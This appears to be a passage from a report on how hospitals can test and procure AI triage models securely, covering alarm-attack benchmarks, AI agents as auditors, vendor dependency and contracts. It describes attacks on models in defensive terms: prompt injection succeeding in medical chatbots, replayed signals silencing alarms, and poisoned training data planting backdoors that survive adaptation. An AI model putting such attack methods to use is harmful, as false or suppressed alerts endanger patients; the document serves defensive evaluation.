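The notes test should also include messages containing instructions to the software. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, such attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 simulated conversations. A few messages would reveal a weakness that severe, but rarer failures take many more attempts to find. If 60 altered records produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 5%, and it could be higher for an attacker who picks the most effective alterations rather than random ones.

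### What IoMT-SecAlarmBench adds to the sensor test

IoMT-SecAlarmBench, the August 2026 benchmark by Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, is a ready-made version of the two-sensor test. It uses ten-second windows of recorded heart tracings and fingertip pulse signals. A window counts as real deterioration if it extends past an alarm that experts judged genuine, and as a sensor fault if visible signal problems cover more than a tenth of it. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins created attacks by altering each of 1,173 clean windows in more than 30 ways.

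They then ran the same alarm program on the clean and altered versions of each window. The comparison shows whether the attack triggered a new alarm or silenced an existing one.

The six detectors tested were trained only on normal signals, with thresholds meant to flag about 10% of normal windows. They caught 89% to 98% of attacks that held a signal outside its plausible range for a second or more, 38% to 68% of similar attacks that stayed within the range, and at most 20% of attacks that replayed an old piece of signal.

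The classifier that almost never recognised genuine medical events still had an F1 score of 0.97 for attacks. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of attack warnings that are right, and 1 is perfect. Of the 92 windows with real deterioration, the classifier labelled 71 as attacks and 19 as sensor faults. A buyer who saw only the F1 score for attacks would not know about this weakness. Training on more examples of real deterioration helped only a little.

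The alarm comparison also showed a drawback of requiring two signals to agree, a rule many monitors use to reduce false alarms. An attacker who altered only the heart tracing could create a false alarm in up to 41% of windows on a monitor that used the tracing alone, but in no more than about 2% on a monitor that required agreement. However, an attacker who replayed two seconds of old pulse signal on the second monitor silenced 38% of the alarms in recordings of real emergencies, because that monitor suppressed alarms when the signals disagreed.

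The 38% comes from only 47 windows, and the monitor was a simple research program that already missed many real alarms before any attack. The exact figure will not apply to a commercial monitor, but the problem could. The benchmark's code is public, so a hospital can ask its monitor supplier to run the recordings through the supplier's own alarm software and report created alarms separately from silenced ones.

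### AI agents as security auditors

Few hospitals employ anyone who can program attacks on a machine-learning model. Eniolade's July 2026 study tested whether AI agents could do this work. Each agent received a model file, patient data and written instructions, and could run up to 40 commands in an isolated container without internet access. The agent had to program four tests, combine the results into a score from 0 to 100 and write a report.

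| Test | Weight in the score |
|---|---|
| How much accuracy falls after small, harmful changes to the inputs | 35% |
| Whether the output reveals which patients were in the training data | 25% |
| Whether predicted risks match actual frequencies | 20% |
| How far a patient's values must move before the prediction changes | 20% |

Three agents each did 18 runs across six models, three for breast samples and three for deaths in intensive care. A report counted as correct if its total was within 5 points of the reference and each part was within 0.10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 produced a correct report every time. GPT-4o did so in 11 runs. In five others it stopped before writing a report, and in one it submitted an empty file. In the remaining run it got all four parts right but added them up wrongly, reporting 34.84 instead of 56.84. The 54 runs cost about $47.

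The results show that the agents can carry out an audit when given detailed instructions for each test, but not whether they can find a weakness nobody has described. The tests also left out data poisoning, and all six models were fairly simple, with tables of numbers as input.

The score is a poor basis for approval. It comes from another preprint by Eniolade that has not yet been peer reviewed, and 45% of it measures privacy and the accuracy of predicted risks. A model with no resistance to small input changes could still score 65 if it were perfect on the other three tests, which would raise its rating from "not recommended" to "conditional". A hospital should therefore set a separate limit for each test. It can still use an agent to write and repeat the tests cheaply if a person checks the code and recalculates the results.

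### A surge of 30 alerts an hour

An attacker can hide a real alert among false ones, and a faulty gateway can have the same effect. Suppose a response team can check 12 alerts an hour and starts receiving 30 an hour. The queue grows by 18 an hour, so after two hours 36 alerts are waiting. If the team takes them in order, a real alert that arrives then waits $36 \div 12 = 3$ hours.

The table compares this with other ways of handling the queue. All the figures are hypothetical and based on the rule applying from the start of the surge.

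| Rule | Wait for a real alert after two hours |
|---|---|
| Take alerts in order | 3 hours |
| Highest scores first, with 10 alerts an hour scoring high | About 15 minutes if it scores high, up to 18 hours if it scores low |
| Highest scores first, but every false alert scores high too | 3 hours, or longer if it scores low |
| Show only the first 12 alerts in each hour | Up to 36 minutes, with a 60% chance that staff never see it |
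| Combine the alerts from one faulty gateway (24 of the 30) | A few minutes for patients on other gateways |

Sorting by score helps the team reach a real alert with a high score quickly, because only 10 high-scoring alerts arrive each hour and the team can check 12. That leaves time for only two lower-scoring alerts an hour, and 36 of them are waiting after two hours. At that rate, a real alert at the back of the queue would wait 18 hours if the surge lasted that long. An attacker who can make the false alerts score high removes the benefit of sorting. The hospital can limit the harm by moving any alert up the queue after a set time, or by reserving a few checks an hour for low-scoring alerts.

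Capping keeps the queue short by discarding alerts. At 30 alerts an hour, the first 12 arrive within 24 minutes, and staff would never see a real alert that came in the remaining 36 minutes. Combining alerts from one gateway is safer, as long as ward nurses immediately check every patient connected to it. Otherwise, a real emergency among those patients would be reported only as a technical fault.

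*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) modelled radiology software that moves scans with signs of a blood clot in the lung up the reading list. As the software flags more scans, the time saved for patients with clots rises at first, then falls because false positives get ahead of them. Adding a fourth radiologist during working hours reduced the saving almost to zero because there was hardly any queue left to sort. A hospital can use a queueing model like the one in *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) to replace the averages in this example with its own staffing figures.

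### How large a simulated change should be

Every model fails if the simulated changes are too large and passes if they are too small. It is hard to choose one size that suits all measurements. In the test of Eniolade's breast model, the software shifted each measurement by 0.15. The average area of a cell nucleus in that dataset is about 650 and the average smoothness is about 0.1, so the same shift is trivial for the area but more than doubles the smoothness. Part of the large drop in accuracy may come from values that no laboratory would report.

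A hospital can set the size of the test changes separately for each field. The smallest change should match the normal difference between two measurements of the same patient. The largest should be one that both the system's checks and a busy nurse would probably miss. To find that limit, testers can mix altered records with real ones and ask clinicians to pick out which were altered.

Combinations of values should also be plausible. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues found that closely related diagnosis codes can contradict each other. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes are neighbours in the coding system but almost never appear in the same record, so the software added a code only if it often occurred alongside the existing one. Changes over time should be plausible too. Adding independent noise at every time step, as in the creatinine test, can make creatinine jump up and down in a way rarely seen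 in patients.

A hospital's security test needs to simulate intentional misrepresentation, and a realistic attack does not have to resemble ordinary practice. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of robustness tests, classified the study in which Omar and colleagues invented medical findings as not mimicking the real world, because it involved intentional misrepresentation. That is a fair objection if the aim is to predict everyday errors, but it does not apply to a security test.

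### Who runs the test and what they need from the vendor

Neither the vendor nor the team that chose the product should design the test alone. Clinicians can write the patient cases and expected results, while security staff make the changes. Someone outside the purchasing team should keep the expected results and decide whether the model has passed. Some cases should stay secret, because a vendor that knows them all can adjust the model to pass.

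Small hospitals could share a set of cases, as they do in the Leapfrog programme. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* recommends similar tests at least once a year for new AI tools that help with medication orders. The same schedule seems reasonable for triage models.

Many vendors will not hand over the model file, but most of the acceptance test does not need it. The testers only have to submit altered records and read the resulting scores and alerts, and Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues had no more access than that. Eniolade gave the agents the model file, but three of the four tests could run on predictions alone, using the hospital's past records. The fourth, the privacy test, requires a list of patients in the training data.

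In the test with small, harmful changes, Eniolade's agents used a simple stand-in model to work out the direction of each change. A hospital could do the same, but a good score could mean either that the triage model resists such changes or that the stand-in imitates it poorly. Eniolade could not tell which was true of two models that scored a perfect 1.0.

If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the hospital needs a contractual right to submit enough test records. Without the weights and the training data, the hospital cannot check for signs of poisoning and has to rely on the vendor's account of where the data came from and who could change it. If the vendor refuses to score altered records, the hospital can still test its own alert settings and how its staff cope with a surge in alerts, but it will not know how the model responds to false data.

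## Working out how far one vendor's failure would spread

A hospital learns little about the companies that keep a triage model running by testing its own copy of the model. If one of those companies makes a mistake or lets an intruder in, every hospital that depends on it could receive false alerts, or no alerts, on the same day. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A hospital can work out how exposed it is by drawing a dependency map, which shows everything a product needs to produce an alert and who controls each part.

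### Drawing the map

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Sector Mapping and Risk Toolkit* (2025) explains how to map a workflow and the vendors it depends on. More than 80 American healthcare organisations, government bodies and advisers worked on it. A team from clinical departments, IT, finance and purchasing draws a box for each step in the workflow and an arrow for each transfer of data. The team names the vendor behind every box and arrow, including automatic steps and links between programs that most staff never see. It also marks risky connections, such as those that allow traffic in both directions.

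The toolkit comes with 17 ready-made maps for functions such as laboratories and diagnostic radiology. These do not show AI separately, so a hospital has to add its triage models itself. For each model, the map should include at least the six links below. The speeds are rough expectations, not measurements.

| Link | What to find out | How a fault reaches other hospitals | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
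| Product | Exact version, and how many hospitals use it | Every copy has the same flaw | It is already there, and appears when conditions bring it out |
| Hosting | Whose servers run it, and whether hospitals share them | Shared servers send everyone wrong scores or none | Seconds to minutes |
| Update channel | Who can send an update, and whether it installs itself | The vendor sends all customers the same bad update | Minutes to hours if automatic, weeks if each hospital installs it |
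| General model | Which company trained it, and who decides when the version changes | Every product built on it changes, including those of competing vendors | The same day if products always use the newest version, months if vendors test it first |
| Record system | Which fields and alert screens the product uses | A renamed field or changed unit misleads the model wherever the change goes | Minutes to months, depending on who installs it |
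| Remote access | Which vendor accounts can log in, and what they can change | An intruder with a vendor's login enters one hospital after another | Hours to days, or less if one account opens every hospital |

A general model is a large model that one company trains for many purposes and other vendors adapt for their own products. Two triage products with different names may depend on the same general model, and a hospital usually has to ask to find out.

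The speed of each link matters because a fault spreads until someone notices it. Suppose a vendor with 100 hospitals releases a faulty update and the first hospital notices after three days. If the update installs automatically within an hour, all 100 have it by then. If the hospitals install updates on their own schedules, spread evenly over 30 days, only about 10 have it. But the repair will also be slow to reach those 10 unless they install it ahead of schedule.

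Hospitals that train a model together should include one another when they map how far a failure could spread. In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own patients' data and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server, which combines them. This protects patients' privacy, but nobody can inspect all the data. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which one of 20 to 50 hospitals sends corrupted changes and every participant's model starts to misclassify rare cancers. They cite a simulation in which one malicious member's attack succeeded at least 60% of the time with 250 poisoned samples.

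Hospitals also need to map the fallback, the procedure staff use when the model is off or not trusted. Suppose a hospital buys a deterioration score from one vendor and image triage software from another, and keeps spare computers with copies of patient records in case either fails. If both products run in the same data centre and the spare computers use the hospital's ordinary login service, a fault in the data centre and another in the login service could disable both products and the spare computers. The Health Sector Coordinating Council tells hospitals to look for supporting systems like these, including single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many programs. The finished map would also be useful to an attacker, and the Council gives its own full maps only to organisations it has vetted.

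### Testing the map against two kinds of failure

Once the map is complete, the team imagines losing each vendor in turn. In the Council's standard test, the hospital learns at 4 p.m. on a Friday that an intruder has compromised the vendor and that its product is completely unavailable. Nobody knows when it will return, and the team has to assume that the outage will last weeks or months, that no government help is coming, and that the hospital cannot enforce its contract. The team then lists what can continue, for how long, and which existing workarounds would last.

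This is a good test of a lost service, but a triage model can also fail while it keeps running. In a second test, the team could imagine that scores arrive on time and look plausible, but a third of the alerts are false because of a fault at the vendor, and nobody phones to warn the hospital. The team then has to work out who would notice first, what that person would compare the scores with, and how many patients staff would have treated by then.

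The two tests can rank the same vendors differently. Losing a deterioration score for a week may do little harm on a ward where nurses still add up NEWS2 on paper. Wrong scores from the same product could do much more, especially if high scores automatically call the rapid-response team. For a billing system, an outage is probably worse than wrong output, since staff can correct wrong bills later but a hospital without income may run out of cash.

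### The arithmetic of common-cause failure

Suppose that each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure in its triage model. The expected number of failures is 100 × 1% = 1 a year, whether or not the hospitals share a vendor. Sharing a vendor changes how the failures are grouped. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more hospitals fail in the same year is

$$P(X \ge 10) = \sum_{k=10}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.01^{k}\, 0.99^{100-k} \approx 0.000000076$$

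or about 1 in 13 million. If every failure comes from one fault at a shared vendor, either all the hospitals fail or none do, and the chance is 1%.

Real hospitals usually fall between these extremes. The table adds two hypothetical cases. In one, each hospital has a 0.9% chance of failing alone and a 0.1% chance of failing along with all the others. In the other, four vendors supply 25 hospitals each.

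| Arrangement | Expected failures a year | Chance of a year with no failures | Chance that 10 or more fail | Chance that 50 or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 37% | 1 in 13 million | Practically zero |
| A tenth of the risk is shared | 1 | 40% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Four vendors | 1 | 96% | 3.9% | 0.06% |
| One vendor | 1 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

When even a tenth of each hospital's risk is shared, the chance of ten or more failures rises from 1 in 13 million to 1 in 1,000. A health system that estimates this chance from each hospital's separate failure record, without accounting for what the hospitals share, will therefore underestimate it by a factor of thousands.

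A clean record is also much weaker evidence of safety when hospitals share a vendor. If that vendor has a 1% chance of failure each year, it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. A hundred independent hospitals with the same individual risk would almost certainly have several failures in that time, so their systems would look less safe even though the average risk is identical.

Splitting the 100 hospitals evenly among four vendors makes a failure that affects ten or more hospitals about four times as likely, because any of the four vendors could fail. But each failure would usually affect 25 hospitals instead of 100. This is probably better for patients, since unaffected hospitals nearby can take ambulances or lend staff. When every hospital in a region has the same fault, they all need help at once, often from the same few engineers at the vendor.

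### How many hospitals share a vendor

Record systems are among the most widely shared links between hospitals. TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment* cites 2025 figures from KLAS, a research firm, that give Epic 43.7% of the US market for acute-care hospitals. Epic's share of beds is higher, at 56.9%, because its customers tend to be bigger hospitals. The article gives Oracle Health 21.9% of the hospitals and MEDITECH 14.7%. These three companies therefore supply about 80% of hospitals, and two hospitals picked at random have at least a 26% chance of using the same vendor.

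Only two health systems with more than ten hospitals chose a new record system for the whole organisation in 2025, and both picked Epic. KLAS Research also found Epic growing among small health systems and standalone hospitals, which are the least likely to have staff who could replace a failed model.

A hospital that uses Epic's record system does not necessarily use Epic's triage models. ASTP (2025), the federal health IT office, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI with their record systems in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Most of them used models from their record vendor, according to TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR-integrated predictive AI spikes*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that adoption was 90% among hospitals with the leading record vendor and 50% among the rest.

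If the leading vendor is Epic, about 39% of hospitals (90% of 43.7%) use both its records software and some kind of predictive AI. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two years. It also includes billing models and other companies' products, so the share of hospitals running any one Epic triage model must be smaller. A firmer figure is the 731 hospitals that were using version 2 of Epic's sepsis model in August 2025.

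Even those 731 hospitals could be affected differently, because each can fine-tune the model and choose its own threshold. A fault that added ten points to every score would probably produce many more false alerts at some than at others.

### When many institutions use the same algorithm

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many institutions "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease could wipe out. This happens partly because few institutions have the resources to build their own systems, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), which lists healthcare among the affected fields.

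Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can be harmful even if the shared algorithm doesn't break down. When many employers rank job applicants with the same algorithm, their combined decisions can be worse than if each had used its own, less accurate method. An intuitive reason is that separate methods make different mistakes, so one employer can still hire a good applicant whom another has underrated.

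Hospitals do not compete for patients in this way, so the proof does not apply directly to triage. But a similar problem arises when two hospitals assess the same patient. Suppose a patient with sepsis triggers no alert at one emergency department, goes home and then tries another. If each department's model has a sensitivity of 80% and the two models err independently, both will miss 4% of patients with sepsis. If the departments use the same model and the patient's readings have not changed, both will miss 20%. A shared model can also repeat a false alert when a patient transfers, and a doctor at the second hospital may mistake the repeated alert for confirmation.

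Systems from different vendors may still fail on the same patients. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether systems that share components make mistakes about the same people. Sharing training data reliably made these shared mistakes more common, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. The results for shared general models were mixed and depended heavily on how developers had adapted the model. A hospital that wants an independent second model should therefore ask where the model's training data came from, as well as who sells it.

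Such a model can be just as accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that make different predictions for individual people.

Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan reject the common objection that monoculture shuts more people out of jobs. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, 10 people will go without a job however many algorithms the employers use. This argument is convincing for hiring but fails for alerts, because the number of alerts is not fixed. A hospital alerts staff to every patient whose score is above the threshold, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that their argument does not hold when employers hire everyone above a fixed score.

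They take more seriously the objection that using one algorithm wastes information that several could provide. They suggest combining several algorithms into one, which can do at least as well as using them separately, although they are unsure whether this is practical. A sepsis score built this way might make fewer mistakes about individual patients, but its vendor would still have one update channel and one set of servers, so a fault in either could reach every customer.

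### What hospitals gain by sharing

A vendor serving 100 hospitals can afford a security team that most of those hospitals could not afford alone. If sharing a vendor cuts each hospital's yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.2%, the expected number of hospital failures per year falls from 1 to 0.2.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is for hospitals to fail together. If the harm is proportional to the number of hospitals, any reduction in the chance of failure is an improvement. But if the harm grows with the square of that number, ten hospitals failing together is 100 times as bad as one failing alone. The shared vendor's yearly chance of failure would then have to be about 0.02%, one-fiftieth of a single hospital's, to keep the expected harm the same. The real relationship is probably somewhere in between. A large vendor is also a more attractive target,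 because one successful intrusion could give an attacker access to all its customers.

Sharing a model also makes some faults easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when results depend on one algorithm instead of a complicated mixture. In the New York test of Epic's sepsis model for children, pooling the eight sites' cases narrowed the margin of error for sensitivity from 19 percentage points at a single site to about 7. The sites could combine their results because they had all tested the same model.

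A shared product is also often quicker to repair, since the vendor can send one correction to every hospital. But the correction usually goes through the same update channel that can deliver a fault, so a channel that can fix every hospital within an hour could also spread a fault to all of them that quickly.

### Data theft at vendors

Xsolis sells AI software that helps hospitals manage the use of their services and deal with insurers. A targeted phishing attack on 22 January 2026 let an intruder copy files on 1.4 million people, including Social Security numbers and treatment information, according to TechTarget's *Healthcare AI platform Xsolis suffers data breach impacting 1.4M individuals*. Xsolis said it contained the attack as soon as it discovered it and had found no evidence of misuse of the data. It did not publish a list of affected customers, but Mayo Clinic, UW Medicine and VHC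 Health posted notices. About 23,600 of the affected people were UW Medicine patients.

Mayo Clinic said it learned of the incident on 23 April, 13 weeks after the attack. If the intruder had changed a triage model's scores instead of copying files, and the vendor had taken as long to tell its customers, those customers could have been acting on false scores for three months.

The theft at Oracle Health, the second-largest record vendor, began as early as 22 January 2025 and involved older Cerner systems. Becker's Hospital Review's *13 health systems affected by Oracle Health data breach* (2026) lists the health systems that had reported by 5 January 2026 that they were affected. They include dozens of hospitals. Oracle Health had asked its customers to delay notifying patients during the investigation.

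Neither incident involved false alerts, but both show that an intruder at one company can reach the data of many hospitals. After such a theft, a hospital should ask the vendor whether the stolen login could also change anything, such as a model file, a threshold or an update, because an intruder needs write access to falsify an alert directly.

Omega Systems surveyed 200 healthcare executives and IT leaders, and about 85% said a vendor had disrupted their operations at least once in the past year. The survey was not specifically about AI, and Omega benefits from a high number because it sells security services.

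### Loss of service

The attack on Change Healthcare combined data theft with a loss of service. The company, part of UnitedHealth Group, processes claims, prescriptions and insurers' approvals, handling 15 billion transactions a year. On 21 February 2024, a ransomware group encrypted large parts of its systems. The Health Sector Coordinating Council says the intruders also compromised health information on at least 190 million people.

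Nearly 1,000 hospitals answered an American Hospital Association survey (AHA, 2024) between 9 and 12 March. Of these, 94% reported financial effects, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, and nearly 40% said patients were having difficulty getting care because insurers' approvals were delayed. Among the hospitals whose cash flow suffered, nearly 60% put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. Hospitals with serious problems may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the shares for all US hospitals could be lower.

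Two-thirds of hospitals said switching to another company was difficult or very difficult, and 81% found their workarounds only somewhat successful. According to AHA, the effects also varied with how much a hospital relied on Change Healthcare and whether it had other vendors. Almost no organisation had a plan for losing the company, and few had realised how much depended on it. A dependency map could have shown them this, although it would not have provided a replacement.

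In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, not an attack, crashed Windows machines around the world. A study in *JAMA Network Open* estimated that this disrupted digital services at at least 759 US hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The researchers identified 1,098 disrupted services, of which they classed 239 as patient-facing, 169 as relevant to hospital operations and 58 as relevant to research. These figures measure how far the outage spread, but not its effect on patients' health.

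CrowdStrike's software has no clinical purpose, so a dependency map that listed only the companies that handle patient data or produce alerts would have left it out. The map should therefore include the security software and operating system on every computer that runs the model or displays its alerts. The number of hospitals affected, 759, is close to the 731 that use version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. A faulty update to a popular triage model could in principle affect about as many hospitals, but staff would take much longer to notice a slightly wrong score than a row of blank screens.

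### Whether anyone has altered a clinical model at a vendor

None of these incidents is known to have been an integrity compromise of a clinical model. Abtahi and colleagues argue that hospitals should prepare for one, but they do not offer a clinical example either. Their main precedent is SolarWinds, a software company outside health care. Attackers altered its software before release, and the company distributed the altered version to thousands of organisations. The attack showed that an integrity compromise can spread through an update channel.

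Such a compromise may still have happened, since altered scores would not come to light the way data thefts and outages do. After a data theft, a vendor may have a legal duty to notify patients, and in an outage everyone can see that the system is down. A false deterioration alert caused by tampering looks like any other false alert. To identify the tampering, someone would have to notice a change in the number or pattern of alerts, rule out new patients, new staff habits and ordinary software faults, and then find evidence of an intruder.

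### The estimate of 50 to 200 institutions

Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one poisoned vendor model could affect 50 to 200 institutions. In their scenario, a foreign government, a competitor or someone inside the company adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples while the vendor trains a general medical model. The samples create a backdoor that remains when hospitals adapt the model to their own patients. The researchers expect that finding the backdoor would take more than a year.

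The paper gives the scenario a medium confidence rating, meaning that similar studies in related fields support it. But that support concerns whether the attack is possible. The paper cites research on backdoors that survive later training, along with the SolarWinds attack, which reached thousands of organisations. Neither leads to the figures 50 and 200. The range is an expert's guess that nobody has validated. It is not calculated from any vendor's number of customers, and elsewhere the paper refers to "dozens to hundreds" of institutions.

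A hospital can make a better estimate for a particular product by starting with the number of customers:

$$\text{hospitals with the backdoor} = \text{customers} \times \text{share with the poisoned version} \times \text{share where it survives adaptation}$$

For example, if a vendor supplies 200 hospitals, 60% of them have installed the poisoned version, and the backdoor survives in half of those, then 60 hospitals have the backdoor. A vendor with 20 customers has too few to reach the lower end of the range, while one with 731 could exceed the upper end several times over. The survival rate is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on the type of model and how much each hospital retrains it.

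The backdoor may not cause false alerts at every hospital that has it, because the trigger also has to appear in a patient's data. If the trigger is a rare pattern in the vital signs, the attacker has to insert it at each hospital, and might manage this at only 5 of the 60. If the trigger is common, such as a patient's age group, it could cause false alerts at all 60 without further effort from the attacker. But it would also leave a pattern across thousands of patients, which gives investigators a better chance of finding it.

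The range may be too low for a dominant vendor and too high for an attack that needs access to each hospital. It is still useful as a warning that a single poisoned model could affect many hospitals. A hospital deciding whether to buy should use the vendor's actual number of customers.

### A simulation of slow manipulation

Two preprints from 2026 simulate how errors spread through five AI tools in a primary care practice with 1,000 artificial patients. The tools handle scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referrals. None of them is a triage model, and the simulations cover one practice rather than many hospitals. But they help to answer whether a small manipulation stays small, which the range of 50 to 200 leaves open.

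The first, *Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026), does not involve an attacker. It measures how the tools' errors combine, using a scale on which 1 means the errors add up and anything higher means they amplify one another. The researchers treated values above 1.2 as clinically relevant. Two connected tools scored 0.50, because some of their errors cancelled out, and all five in a row scored 1.01. When referrals also fed back into scheduling, so that errors could pass through the tools repeatedly, the score rose to 2.25.

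*Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026) adds eight attacks to the same practice, including one through a supplier. Only a slow, small manipulation crossed the threshold of 1.2. It altered the data by 1% over 100 rounds of feedback and produced a total error of 2.94, compared with 0.31 from accidental drift. A single 10% change without feedback produced a total error of 0.39, which the researchers consider hard to distinguish from ordinary noise.

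They conclude that security tests should include small, persistent manipulation as well as large, sudden changes. This is sensible, but their comparison of the two exaggerates the power of small changes. If the attacker alters the data by 1% in each of 100 rounds, the changes add up to 100%, ten times the single change of 10%. The slow attack also had feedback, while the sudden one did not. A fairer test would give both attacks the same total size and feedback. The feedback probably matters more than the attacker, because in the first simulation feedback alone was enough to cross the threshold.

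The second preprint also reports that a model trained on poisoned data rated 11.7% of patients as less urgent than they were, which would mean missed cases rather than false alerts. A reader would need the same model's rate when trained on clean data to judge how much of this the poisoning caused.

A follow-up, *The Ontological Attack Surface*, examines 275 real hospital admissions and finds that coded records already differ from patients' actual condition in the ways the simulation assumed. This makes the simulation's starting errors more credible but does not show that an attacker could amplify them in a working hospital.

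The supplier attack did not cross the threshold, but this does not contradict the estimate by Abtahi and colleagues. The threshold measures how much errors grow within one practice, while their estimate counts how many institutions receive the same error. A manipulation too small to cause much harm at one hospital could still affect many patients if a vendor sent it to 200.

A slow manipulation at a shared vendor would also be harder to find by comparing hospitals. If every customer's alert rate rises by 1% a month, all of them have about 13% more alerts after a year, but each still looks normal beside the others. To notice the change, a hospital would have to compare its current alert rate with its own rate from before the manipulation began, or with the rates at hospitals that use a different product.

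## Setting terms for the vendor and for model updates

A dependency map shows a hospital which companies could send it false alerts, but the hospital has little control over them except through contracts. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) explains what to ask for in them. The guide is voluntary, and its contributors came from hospitals, insurers and device makers.

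### The guide, phase by phase

The first of the guide's seven phases is phase 0. In this phase, the hospital writes down the problem it wants to solve and considers whether a method without AI would be enough, before evaluating any vendor. Such a method might be enough for predicting deterioration, since the original NEWS points table has outperformed some AI scores.

The hospital then rates the possible harm as low, medium, high or critical. The guide's examples include decision support where clinicians make the final decision (medium), AI-driven triage (high) and fully automated clinical pathways (critical). The same sepsis score might therefore be rated medium if a doctor reviews each alert, high if it reorders the emergency queue, and critical if an alert starts treatment automatically. The hospital should rate how it plans to use the product, rather than the product itself, and repeat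 the rating whenever a protocol changes.

In Phase 1, the hospital examines the vendor. It asks for a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, and an AI bill of materials, which adds the models, training data and outside AI services. It also asks how the vendor checked its training data, what protects the model against data poisoning and prompt injection, and whether earlier versions failed or were recalled. Because the vendor's answers are only claims, the guide also recommends contacting existing customers.

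The same questions apply to products the hospital already owns. A firmware update can add AI to a device, or a newly activated feature can add it to a record system, without anyone starting a review.

Phase 2 covers the contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council considers standard software contracts inadequate because AI models keep changing after the sale. It also wants contracts to bar vendors from using the hospital's data to train or improve models without written consent.

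In phase 3, the hospital tests the product in a separate copy of its systems, lists the ways someone could attack it, and trains staff. For language models, the guide uses a list of ten common weaknesses published by OWASP, a software security organisation. One is "excessive agency", which means giving a system more freedom to act than it needs. In the guide's example, AI should recommend medication changes but not make them. A hospital buying a sepsis score based on vital signs would have to adapt the list.

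Phase 4 covers monitoring and updates. According to the guide, an update can reset security settings to their defaults. An update could also reset an alert threshold. If a hospital had raised its threshold for Epic's sepsis model from the suggested 25 to 37, such a reset would cause more false alerts even if the model had not changed.

Phase 5 is incident response. The vendor agrees to join practice exercises, help investigate incidents, and provide a documented procedure for restoring an earlier working version. The hospital prepares fallback procedures for critical functions and preserves evidence.

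Phase 6 of the guide covers the end of the contract and recommends at least 12 to 18 months' notice before a vendor discontinues a product. However, the vendor may not control the date if its product depends on a general model that another company withdraws. A replacement model needs the same testing as a new product because it may perform differently on the same patients.

On 1 June, the Health Sector Coordinating Council published a companion framework on governance, to be used with the guide (*Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance*, 2026). TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance confronts AI cyber risk, champions governance* lists supply-chain and concentration risks among its topics. It also recommends a committee of programme leads, physicians, IT and security staff, lawyers and patient advocates. Such a committee is well placed to deal with concentration, which can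 build up through purchases that each look reasonable on their own. The committee could compare the component lists from all its contracts and discover that three products depend on the same general model or data centre. It could then choose a different supplier for the next product, or at least a fallback without that dependency.

### Terms that affect false alerts

The table lists eight terms that matter most for a triage model. The notice periods and the 30 days for returning data are examples from the guide.

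| Term | What to ask for | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components and versions | A current list of models, outside services and data sources | The list names an outside service but not its version |
| Right to test | A test copy, and permission to submit altered records | The hospital may not share the results |
| Notice of changes | 30 days for ordinary changes, 72 hours for security fixes, with the vendor's test results | Changes to an outside model do not count |
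| Signed updates | A digital signature that the hospital's system checks before installation | A signature cannot reveal tampering that happened before the vendor signed |
| Refusal and reversal | A right to delay or reject updates, with the old version and settings kept ready | The vendor runs one version for all customers |
| Incident deadline | Notice within hours if scores may be wrong | The deadline covers only data theft |
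| Deletion at the end | Return of data within 30 days, then a certificate of destruction that covers backups | The logs disappear before anyone has copied them |
| Service during an outage | A maximum outage, a telephone contact and a clear "no score" message | The screen keeps showing the last score |

The right to test can conflict with a clause that keeps test results and performance figures confidential, which the guide includes in its list of contract terms. A hospital that accepts this clause without exceptions could not warn other customers about a fault or share the work of testing with them, so it should ask for an exception for safety findings. The guide already says that no contract should restrict what regulators can be told about safety events.

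A signature proves that an update came from the vendor and that nobody changed it on the way. It would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the attackers altered the software before its release.

A hospital that uses its right to refuse an update can miss improvements like those in version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, so it should record why it refused and set a date to reconsider.

The guide's examples of incident deadlines range from 2 to 48 hours, but if the clock starts only when the vendor confirms an incident, the vendor could spend months investigating first. Mayo Clinic learned of the theft at Xsolis 13 weeks after the attack. The hospital should ask for the clock to start when the vendor first suspects that scores are wrong, whether the cause is an intruder or an ordinary fault.

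Vendors often promise a level of uptime, the share of time a service is available. A promise of 99.9% allows almost nine hours of outage a year. A model that sends wrong scores for a week can still have 100% uptime, so the contract also needs a measure of accuracy. A promised PPV would be hard to enforce, because it varies with the hospital's patients and threshold. Instead, when the vendor updates the model, the hospital could run the old and new versions on the same past records and require the new one to find at least as many cases without raising more alerts.

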